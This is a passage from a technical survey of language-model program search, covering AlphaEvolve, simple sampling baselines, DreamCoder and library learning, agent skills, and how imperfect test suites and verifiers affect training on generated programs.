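FunSearch evolved one Python function of ten or twenty lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files of several hundred lines in any language. It uses stronger models from Google's Gemini family, a fast one for many suggestions and a slower one for occasional better ones, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The model usually writes a replacement for a marked passage of code. AlphaEvolve runs each new program on easy tests first and moves on to tests that need more computing only if the program does well, which makes it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on one promising candidate.

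AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in graphics, scientific computing and AI training. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and then to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

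Saving one multiplication per 4×4 block compounds when the scheme is applied recursively. A 4,096×4,096 matrix divides into six levels of nested 4×4 blocks, and (48/49)^6 is about 0.88, so the new scheme needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The extra additions reduce the practical benefit.

AlphaEvolve found the scheme by improving a standard numerical program that adjusts numbers by small steps until they form a valid scheme. Over 15 edits, it added random noise, a different optimiser and a penalty that pulls entries towards whole and half numbers. The score was the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number. The evolved program mainly combines techniques familiar to anyone who trains neural networks, but the scheme it produced was new.

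### Whether anyone got there first, or has done better

Critics soon pointed to older methods with 48 multiplications or fewer. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, cites a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman that needs only 46, provided the arithmetic allows division by 2. A later refinement removed the divisions. These methods work only when a × b equals b × a, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. They therefore can't be applied to blocks, so the saving doesn't compound. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote. Their claim covers only schemes that work on blocks. For those schemes, Strassen's 49 had been the record for 56 years, except in special number systems such as arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already reached 47.

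In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit AlphaEvolve with the discovery but add in a footnote that an earlier paper had announced a similar result. This is a more direct challenge to AlphaEvolve's claim to be first, which is therefore less certain than the correctness of the scheme, since anyone can check that by algebra.

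Dumas and colleagues also found a change of coordinates that turns the scheme into a simpler, equivalent one with ordinary fractions, still using 48 multiplications. This matters in practice because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. The July 2026 version of their paper still gives 48 as the lowest count outside the 0-and-1 arithmetic. Others have since worked on rounding errors, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), and on usable software, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026).

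For other sizes of matrix, a method that uses no language model has kept pace. A flip graph links each valid multiplication scheme to others that a small algebraic change can produce, and a program follows these links to look for schemes with fewer multiplications. Kauers (2025) used this method in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* to improve the known counts for about thirty sizes. AlphaEvolve needed complex numbers to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 one in 96 multiplications. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) reports a scheme with the same count whose only coefficients are −1, 0 and 1. By March 2026, *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) listed 79 improved schemes. Flip-graph search works only for multiplication schemes, whereas AlphaEvolve works on anything with a scoring function, but AlphaEvolve's matrix records don't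 show that language models can find solutions other searches can't.

### More than fifty open problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched answers are probably already optimal.

Most of the highlighted gains are small. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record. It raised the total radius of circles packed into a unit square from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and lowered a constant in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Even small gains can be hard to get on problems that specialists have studied for years. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how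 to state them for the system.

Both also took part in a larger trial, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covered 67 problems. The user again typically supplied the scoring function. The results also depended heavily on the person who set up the search, since a better formulation of the problem or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

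### What Google has used it for

The 2025 paper describes several uses of AlphaEvolve inside Google. A scheduling rule for data centres, only a few lines long, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, as measured by Google after deployment. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made an important piece of training code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of its own underlying model.

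Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many more uses. The figures come from the company or its customers, and the announcement doesn't explain how they were measured.

| Use | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | Model finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
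| Circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | Ten times lower error |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast |
| Molecular simulation models at Schrödinger | About four times as fast |

The size of such a gain depends heavily on how well the old code had been tuned. Google says FM Logistic's routes were already heavily optimised, but the announcement gives no such information about Klarna's model. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

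### A full agent in place of a single edit

In AlphaEvolve, the model proposes an edit and the system scores it. A human engineer, by contrast, would usually read the manual, try a change, measure where the time goes, and fix what broke before calling the result a new version.

NVIDIA's *AVO* (2026), short for "agentic variation operators", uses a coding agent as the variation operator, the step that turns parent programs into a child program. NVIDIA ran the agent for seven days without human help to improve code for attention, the central calculation in language models, on its Blackwell chips. The resulting code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a widely used hand-optimised program. The agent then needed only 30 more minutes to adapt its improvements to a related form of attention.

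"Up to" means these are the best cases among the settings tested, but experts had tuned both rivals thoroughly, so even a gain of a few per cent is a strong result. It is weaker evidence that evolution helped, because an agent that can test and repair its own work for a week might have done nearly as well without a population of programs.

### Changing the weights during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs without training the language model, so a million attempts at the cap set problem left Codey unchanged. Two newer systems also train the model while it works on a single problem, using the score as the reward.

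*ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines a large program database with reinforcement learning. Using an open model with only 8 billion parameters, it set new best-known bounds on two of AlphaEvolve's problems, circle packing and an inequality about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves. Across two models and four tasks, searches with training consistently beat searches without it. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on, which suggests that they had learned something about improving programs in general. But four tasks is a small sample, and the problems all belong to the same broad family.

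*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that changes what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but setting a record takes only one exceptional program, so TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the highest scores. It also replaces the evolutionary database with a simpler rule, borrowed from game-playing programs, that balances promising starting points against neglected ones. The paper reports significantly better results than ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget. If that comparison holds up, the learning contributed more to the results than the evolutionary components did.

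### How much of the work evolution does

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used ablations to find out which parts of FunSearch matter, removing one part at a time and rerunning the search for a certain set of 3,003 vectors. The full system found the whole set in two of five runs. When they gave the model only the original prompt each time, so that no program could build on an earlier one, none of the five runs succeeded, and the average result was clearly worse. Removing the skeleton worsened the results similarly.

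The researchers also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. These runs stayed at least 240 vectors short even after more than 50 million programs, although the researchers had seen FunSearch's best programs when they tuned the random changes. The programs that FunSearch found were new, but it benefited from human data, since the search was far more effective with a model trained on human code than with random changes.

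Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve also did worse without evolution, on both matrix multiplication and the touching spheres problem. But both teams tested their own systems, on only one or two problems each.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran a broader test. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first, repeated sampling, asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran without error into the next prompt, and repeats. It lets programs build on earlier ones but doesn't favour high scorers as parents. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and all received the same sparse instructions. Six of the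 nine show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve, as published | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Points that avoid small triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
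| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. The two simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the expense, so any single result could be due to chance. The team is unlikely to have run it badly, since ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs.

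Results were similar in other tests. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, while repeated sampling beat it in only two. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs per problem.

AlphaEvolve is closed, so nobody outside Google could include it in a comparison at equal cost. Its published results probably took far more money and expert advice. On the touching spheres problem, no $20 method came near the record, perhaps because models tend to list spheres from scratch instead of extending known arrangements. Larger budgets may favour evolution on such problems. Gideoni and colleagues doubt this holds in general, and cite work from 2026 in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs when each experiment cost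 hundreds of dollars.

Design differences between complex systems can still matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open rival on six of nine problems at matched budgets. That comparison didn't include a simple baseline, so it can't show whether any of the three systems was worth its complexity.

I think these findings are compatible. Repeated sampling was the weakest of the three methods on the mathematical problems and clearly the weakest in the competitions, so letting programs build on earlier ones seems to help, as the ablations found. There is much less evidence that carefully selecting parent programs adds anything, at least at these budgets. Newer models may also need less help. FunSearch relied on a small model that could rarely write a good program in one attempt, whereas Gideoni's team used Gemini 2.5.

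Selection can even do harm when scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used three methods to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, and each method selected the design that scored best on a small set of questions. Many of the selected designs had scored well by luck, and their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. All of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

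### New programs, human goals

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are good evidence for the first premise, that a system can write programs containing methods people did not know. The cap set program is the clearest case, because it built a larger set than anyone had found, and a computer can verify the set by checking every triple of points. The model can't have copied the answer from its training data if nobody had written it down.

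People still set the goal of the search by writing the scoring function, and AlphaEvolve will optimize whatever that function measures, even if the function contains a mistake. Writing a good one is often the hard part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, experts worked for many months on stating their goals because they didn't notice some constraints they had forgotten until they saw the first results.

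Reformulating the problem can also improve the result more than the search does. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the $20 comparison lowered the constant in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. None of the systems could have made this change themselves, because the formulation was in code they weren't allowed to edit.

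The same limit applies to the warehouse. The parcels weigh 12,500 kg and a box holds 30 kg, so no program can use fewer than 417 boxes. If the search finds a program that uses 417, it cannot improve further until someone gives it different parcels or a different question.

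## Keeping programs and reusing them on later tasks

FunSearch ends a run with a better program for one problem, but a run on another problem starts again from a skeleton that a person writes. Human programmers keep useful code in libraries so that later jobs take fewer steps, and researchers have tried for years to build program synthesisers that do the same.

### How a library shortens a search

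Suppose a language has 50 built-in operations (primitives) and a task needs a program of eight steps. If any primitive can be used at each step, there are 50^8 possible programs, or about 3.9 × 10^13. Now suppose the system has stored ten functions from earlier tasks and can use them to write the program in four steps. Each step has 60 choices instead of 50, but there are only 60^4 programs of that length, or about 13 million, so the system has about three million times fewer programs to search.

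However, each stored function adds an option at every step of a program. On a task where the ten functions are no use, the program still takes eight steps, and the system has to search 60^8 programs, 4.3 times as many as before. A library can also grow so large that it cancels the benefit of shorter programs. With 2,450 stored functions, finding a four-step program means searching 2,500^4 possibilities, which equals the 50^8 for an eight-step program without the library. So the system needs a rule for what to keep, and preferably a way to narrow the options at each step.

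### DreamCoder

The best-known system with both is DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). People give it a small starting language and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, and it repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the first phase, "waking", the system uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve the tasks, and saves up to five solutions per task.

In the second phase, "abstraction", it looks for shared structure in those solutions. Suppose it has solved two list tasks, which in Python would look like this:

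```python
def double_all(xs):
    return [] if not xs else [xs[0] * 2] + double_all(xs[1:])

def subtract_one(xs):
    return [] if not xs else [xs[0] - 1] + subtract_one(xs[1:])
```

Only the operation on `xs[0]` differs. DreamCoder can pull the rest out into a new function, known to programmers as `map`, that applies any operation to every item of a list. Shared structure is usually harder to see, so the system first rewrites each solution in many equivalent ways. This example has about 10^14 rewritings, which DreamCoder can search in minutes using a compact data structure.

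It keeps a new function if doing so lowers this total:

size of the library + size of all the solutions, rewritten to use the library

If a fragment is six symbols long and its new name takes one, storing it adds six symbols to the library and each use saves five. The total length rises by one if only one solution uses the fragment, so the system leaves it out, but falls by nine if three solutions use it. The real calculation measures size in bits, so calls to frequently used functions take fewer bits, and a constant sets how heavily the library's length counts.

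Compression favours functions that shorten the solutions already found, which may not be the functions that help later. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that has drawn a hexagon with sides of length 3. Compression may favour a polygon function that fixes the side length at 3, because a version that also takes the length as an input needs an extra symbol in every call. A programmer would choose the second version. Wong and colleagues improved DreamCoder's libraries by supplying more human data, in the form of task descriptions such as "large six gon". The word "gon" is a clue that polygons deserve a function of their own.

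The third phase, "dreaming", trains the network. A hundred tasks are too few for that, so DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library, runs them to produce invented tasks, solves those, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training material comes from these dreams and half from real tasks. The dreams improve as the library does. At first the drawing programs it invents make little more than line segments, but after twenty cycles they make elaborate figures that appear nowhere in the training tasks.

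The library reduces the number of steps, and the network reduces the number of plausible choices at each one. Ellis and colleagues tested the combination in eight domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218, half for testing | About 20 new functions, each built on earlier ones |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | Solved 3.7% before learning, 79.6% after |
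| Line drawings | 160, half for testing | Nearly all solved |
| Block towers | 107, half for testing | Nearly all solved |
| Text patterns | 256 columns from web spreadsheets | Learned patterns for dates, phone numbers and prices |
| Curves | Polynomials and simple fractions | Found formulas with few unneeded constants |
| Physics formulas | 60 | 93% found after eight cycles |
| Basic recursive programming | 20 | All solved |

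DreamCoder learned to sort lists by reusing functions from its library. It first built a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest item, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. With these functions, a sorting program took five function calls. The same program written in the starting primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that blind search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

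They also tested the system with one part removed at a time. It solved fewer test tasks without the library or without the network, and on drawings and towers no reduced version or rival system solved more than 60%. This is good evidence that stored functions can help a search, at least within families of tasks that share parts, such as drawings and towers.

DreamCoder's results are weaker evidence about whether a system can learn beyond human-supplied data. People chose the tasks, and most runs began with a language that already contained useful operations such as `map`. The exception was the programming run in the last row of the table, where DreamCoder started with recursion and a few primitives from 1959 Lisp, an early programming language. It rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, using about a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning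 so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they recommend building in more knowledge at the start.

### Language models that write their own tools

A language model can already program, so it can write a reusable function without a compression algorithm or a network trained for the domain. In 2023 several groups built agents on this idea. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, stored the programs that worked and reused them later. LATM and CREATOR had models write general tools before applying them to particular problems. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as keeping a tool if it worked on a task or if the model judged it worth keeping.

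Such systems usually scored higher than the models they were built on, and their developers usually credited the library. Higher scores don't establish that later tasks used the stored code, but anyone with the logs can check whether they did.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined whether two mathematical systems reuse what they store. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that software can check. It also stores lemmas (small proven results) for use in other proofs. Of the over 20,000 lemmas it had learned, it gave the model only 1,233 in the final attempts that solved a problem, and exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions.

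The other system, TroVE, writes 15 Python programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Five of the programs ignore the library, five create a new function, and five must use a stored one. Across 3,201 test questions, TroVE ended up with 15 functions of its own. Two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, were reused a total of three times in correct answers.

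The team then stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, and it solved only one fewer, although this test covered just 12 problems. TroVE did better on three of the four subjects tested when it had no access to the library but still wrote 15 programs per question. More attempts and a majority vote apparently helped it more than the library did.

A stored lemma could still be useful as a model to imitate. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) looked for this by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared, in the same order, in the finished proofs. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved resembled the proof at hand more than lemmas it hadn't retrieved, but they were no more likely to resemble two different proofs, so the system was writing lemmas that helped with one problem at a time.

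They also compared LEGO-Prover's accuracy with that of Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that repeatedly prompts the model for a formal proof and keeps no library. Earlier comparisons had given both methods the same number of attempts. But one LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, because other processes write and revise lemmas in the background.

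| Model and share of the test problems | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, the library system's lead disappears when the costs are made equal. The last three rows are based on small samples, so these figures are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a slight one.

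The audits do not settle whether language models can build useful libraries under better conditions. Berlot-Attwell's team suspected that the questions given to TroVE were too varied for reuse to help, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common. They suggested using a symbolic algorithm to find shared code, as DreamCoder does, or training models specifically to write reusable functions. *DreamProver* (2026) attempts to build a useful library of lemmas, which the system keeps across problems and continually merges and prunes. It reports better performance on later theorems. Given the LEGO-Prover result, establishing that claim requires counting how often proofs share a lemma and giving the rival method the same computing budget.

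### Skills written by people and skills written by models

Current agents store procedures in a looser form. Makers of coding agents use the word "skill" for a folder with a file named SKILL.md that explains in ordinary language how to do a type of job. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and worked examples. The agent loads it when a task seems to call for it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about two million skills from public sources.

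Li and colleagues also measured whether skills help on 87 practical tasks in fields from cybersecurity to finance, each with an automatic test of the result. Contributors wrote the skills independently of the tasks, and the team rejected any that gave away an answer. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the team also had the agent write its own skills and then solve the task with only those.

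| Agent and model | No skills | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written than with none. Some never opened the skills, some diverted effort from the task to write them, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. An earlier version of the benchmark, which the survey *SoK* (2026) summarises, also showed no benefit, but the average loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm depends on the tasks and agents.

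This result covers only skills that the agents wrote before attempting the task, when they had no failures to learn from and no program that had already passed a test. They could only write down what the model had already learned. Human-written skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in software engineering and mathematics, by about ten. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contains less of the relevant procedure for science. If so, the human-written skills helped because they supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

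Later systems revise a skill instead of writing it once. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill, optimises it automatically, and reports a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 42.9% for self-written skills and 45.5% for no skills. This contradicts any general claim that models can't write good skills. But the system tailors each skill to a task, so the result doesn't establish that skills written for one task help with the next. Few benchmarks test this. In a comparison of six agent benchmarks, *SkillFlow* (2026) lists itself as the only one in which agents build up skills over a series of tasks.

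A growing collection also brings back the problem of too many choices. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the same curated skills helped substantially less when agents had to choose which to load, and when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000.

### An agent that extends its own language

A wrong function in a library is worse than a useless one, because every later program that calls it will be wrong too. In 2026, Chuang's team at PayPal built an agent that tries to keep wrong functions out of its library without using an answer key. It answers questions about a merchant's transactions, such as "how much did my top buyer spend?", by writing short expressions in a small language of exact operators. The language grows while the model's weights stay fixed.

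The agent works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model invents a question and writes an expression that answers it. In a separate step, it sees only the question and writes a second expression. The agent keeps the question and its answer if the two expressions give the same value for each of 63 invented merchants and no earlier question had the same set of values. Starting from ten kinds of question and nine operators, the first round produced 82 proposals, of which 40 ran, 35 passed the comparison and 26 were new. The next two rounds added 18 and 9, as the fixed language began to run out of new questions.

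In the outer loop, the model may write expressions with operators that don't exist yet. The agent counts how often each missing operator is used, and the model tries to write them, starting with the most used. One operator added this way, `per_group_sum`, totals the amounts for each buyer. If buyer A spends $20 and $10 and buyer B spends $5, it returns [30, 5].

To get into the language, a new operator has to pass two main checks. The model writes it twice, in different styles, and both versions must return the same results on the merchants and on awkward inputs such as empty lists. The operator must also obey a conservation law, a relation that ties it to operators the agent already trusts. Here the group totals must add up to the overall total:

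sum(per_group_sum(buyer_ids, amounts)) = sum(amounts)

In the example, both sides are 35. A faulty version that took each buyer's largest purchase would return [20, 5], which adds up to 25, so it would fail. The model also proposes the laws, and these can be wrong. It once wrote a correct operator for group averages but proposed a law that the averages add up to the overall total. They don't, so the agent rejected the operator.

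With two rounds of new operators, the number of question types the agent could answer rose from 10 to 336. As a control, Chuang and colleagues ran one inner round without adding any operators. It still found 69 new question types, slightly more than the 65 found after six operators were added to the language. However, 25 of those 65 used a new operator, while none of the control's did. New operators therefore made new questions answerable, but they don't explain all of the growth. In a longer run, 76 of the first 100 types found after operators were added used a new operator.

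To test the admission rule, the team made small changes to the code of 14 accepted operators, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and kept the 138 variants that behaved differently from the originals. They also wrote by hand six faulty operators designed to get past the rule.

| Rule for admitting an operator | Faulty variants admitted, of 138 | Hand-made faults admitted, of 6 | Correct operators rejected, of 14 |
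|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| Conservation laws only | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Both checks, second version correct | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both checks, same fault in both versions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| The same model judges the code | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The full rule rejected all 138 variants when the second version was correct, including when a model from a different company wrote that version. The set-up made this result almost inevitable, because the team had already discarded every variant that matched the original on the test inputs. The harder test put the same fault in both versions, as might happen when one model misunderstands a job twice. Comparing the versions can't reveal a shared fault, but checking the conservation laws still caught all but ten variants.

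A rule that favours reuse and compression admitted 101 of the 138, but this is weak evidence against DreamCoder, which compresses solutions that have already passed their examples. The last row of the table is a bigger problem for Chuang's team. Asking the model whether the code was correct also caught every faulty variant, as well as the hand-made ones, though it rejected one more good operator than the team's rule did. This test doesn't show that either method is more accurate, but the team prefers its own rule because anyone can rerun the checks and get the same result, which matters for financial records.

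Four of the hand-made faults went undetected because they returned the right totals in the wrong order, such as [5, 30]. The order doesn't affect any sum, average or maximum, and the language cannot look up a particular buyer's total, so no question can currently expose the mistake. The order would matter if the agent later added a lookup operator.

The checks also don't guarantee that an expression answers the question as a person would understand it, because both expressions can agree while being based on the same misreading. Three people reviewed 150 of the generated questions, and a majority judged the expression faithful for 89% of them.

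The rule also worked with models from three other families, admitting no wrong operators from any of them, and on two other collections of records (business ledgers and hospital visits). But these collections are also tables of dated events, and the agent mostly added the same kind of operator to each, one that groups records and then counts or totals them. Standard database languages have long had such operators. The team tried at most three rounds of additions.

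The need for a conservation law also limits which operators the agent can add. On two of the three starting sets, the operator the model requested most was the mode, which finds the most common value in a list, such as the most common country among buyers. Counts per country must add up to the number of transactions, so the agent could add an operator that computes these counts and use it to find how many purchases came from the leading country. The country's name can't be checked with a similar sum, and the agent never gained an operator that could return it.

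## What running a program can and cannot prove

Four faulty operators passed the PayPal agent's checks because none of those checks depended on the order of a list. Any system that judges programs by running them can miss a mistake that its tests don't cover, as happened with the date cleaner's three examples. The second premise, that a computer can give a trustworthy verdict without human help, therefore depends on which verdict the system needs.

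The weakest claim a run can support is that the program didn't crash. Passing a set of tests supports a stronger claim, that the program also returned the expected results on certain inputs. Meeting the specification for every input is stronger still, but running the program can prove this only if there are few enough inputs to try them all.

### A wrong function that passes its tests

This function should return True for leap years in the modern calendar:

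```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

All three tests pass, but a fourth test on the year 1900 would fail. The function returns True for 1900, but a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. The test on 2000 doesn't catch this error because 2000 is divisible by 400, so True is the correct answer.

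Random tests are a poor way to find the mistake. The function is wrong for 6 of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, so a hundred randomly drawn years would miss all six with probability (1 − 6/800)^100, or about 47%. Someone who knows the century rule can expose the mistake with one test, but only by supplying the knowledge the program lacks.

Tests can also reject correct programs. If a task requires an error message for negative years and the test accepts only one exact wording, a program with different wording will fail.

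Both errors are common in real training sets. SWE-Gym is a collection of software repair tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task gives an agent a bug description and judges its patch (its change to the code) with tests the agent can't see. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had models from two companies audit these tests, and counted a suspected error only if running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. On the tasks that remained after the audit, 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. Two of the researchers each reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and agreed with the verdict on 10 and 12 of them respectively. The 26% therefore includes some mistakes, but the counting rule also missed some wrong patches.

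Tests that rejected correct fixes were most common on the hardest tasks. They affected 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one missing sentence to the task description took the model from no successes to seven out of eight. This complicates any search for new abilities, because a problem that a model has never solved may have tests that are almost impossible to pass.

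### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs to solve hard problems and 2% of them are correct. Suppose also that a verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. It accepts 200 correct programs and 490 incorrect ones, so about 71% of those it accepts are incorrect.

In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct programs the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong programs it accepts, then

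share of accepted programs that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The verifier's precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, here 29%. More attempts don't improve it, because correct and wrong acceptances grow in proportion. A hundred attempts at a 2% success rate include at least one correct program 87% of the time, but a system that picks at random among the accepted programs will usually pick a wrong one.

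Precision also depends on how hard the problems are. With the same verifier and a 20% success rate, only 17% of accepted programs would be wrong. At a 2% success rate, keeping that share to 10% would require a verifier that accepts only about one in every 440 wrong programs. A test suite that works well on easy tasks may therefore be useless for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where self-training depends on it most.

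### What precision is worth

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how a verifier's precision affects how much a model gains from training on accepted programs in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. In their first experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete video games for Godot, a free game engine. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates per game description, and the team trained a fresh copy of the model on human-made games plus the candidates that passed a filter.

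The strict filter kept a game only if it launched without errors. After three rounds of training on games that passed this filter, the share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game absent from training. A lenient filter, which opened the project but ignored most errors, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although only 73 of them passed the strict filter. One round of training on games from the strict filter raised the clean-launch rate to 13.6%, while one round on the same number of games from the lenient filter left it at 8.6%.

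A game that launches may still not follow its description. According to a judge that played no part in training, games that did both rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred candidates. Most candidates still either failed to launch or did not follow their description.

The second experiment used a smaller model and programming problems with hidden tests. Zhou and colleagues built training sets of 1,300 generated programs each and varied only the share that passed every test.

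| Share of training programs that pass all tests | Gain on unseen problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is roughly proportional to precision. If this held for the example above, training on its accepted programs would add about two points instead of seven.

Extra search helped much less with a loose filter. Raising the number of candidates per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required programs to pass every test. When the filter kept programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 candidates beat the loose one with 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that precision takes the fewest resources to improve, since both filters run the same tests. They don't count the work of writing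 the tests, and they assume that programs that pass them are correct.

### Which mistakes do the damage

Accepting wrong programs can do more harm than rejecting correct ones, as long as enough correct ones remain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a quarter of the correct training programs with wrong ones, the score on unseen problems fell by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem, while keeping the training set the same size, had no measurable effect.

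In reinforcement learning, a wrong rejection does more harm because training pushes the model away from a correct answer. When the team switched to reinforcement learning and had the verifier reject a quarter of correct attempts, the model's true score on its own attempts was 0.608, compared with 0.696 under a clean verifier. The effect on unseen problems was too uncertain to show which error is worse.

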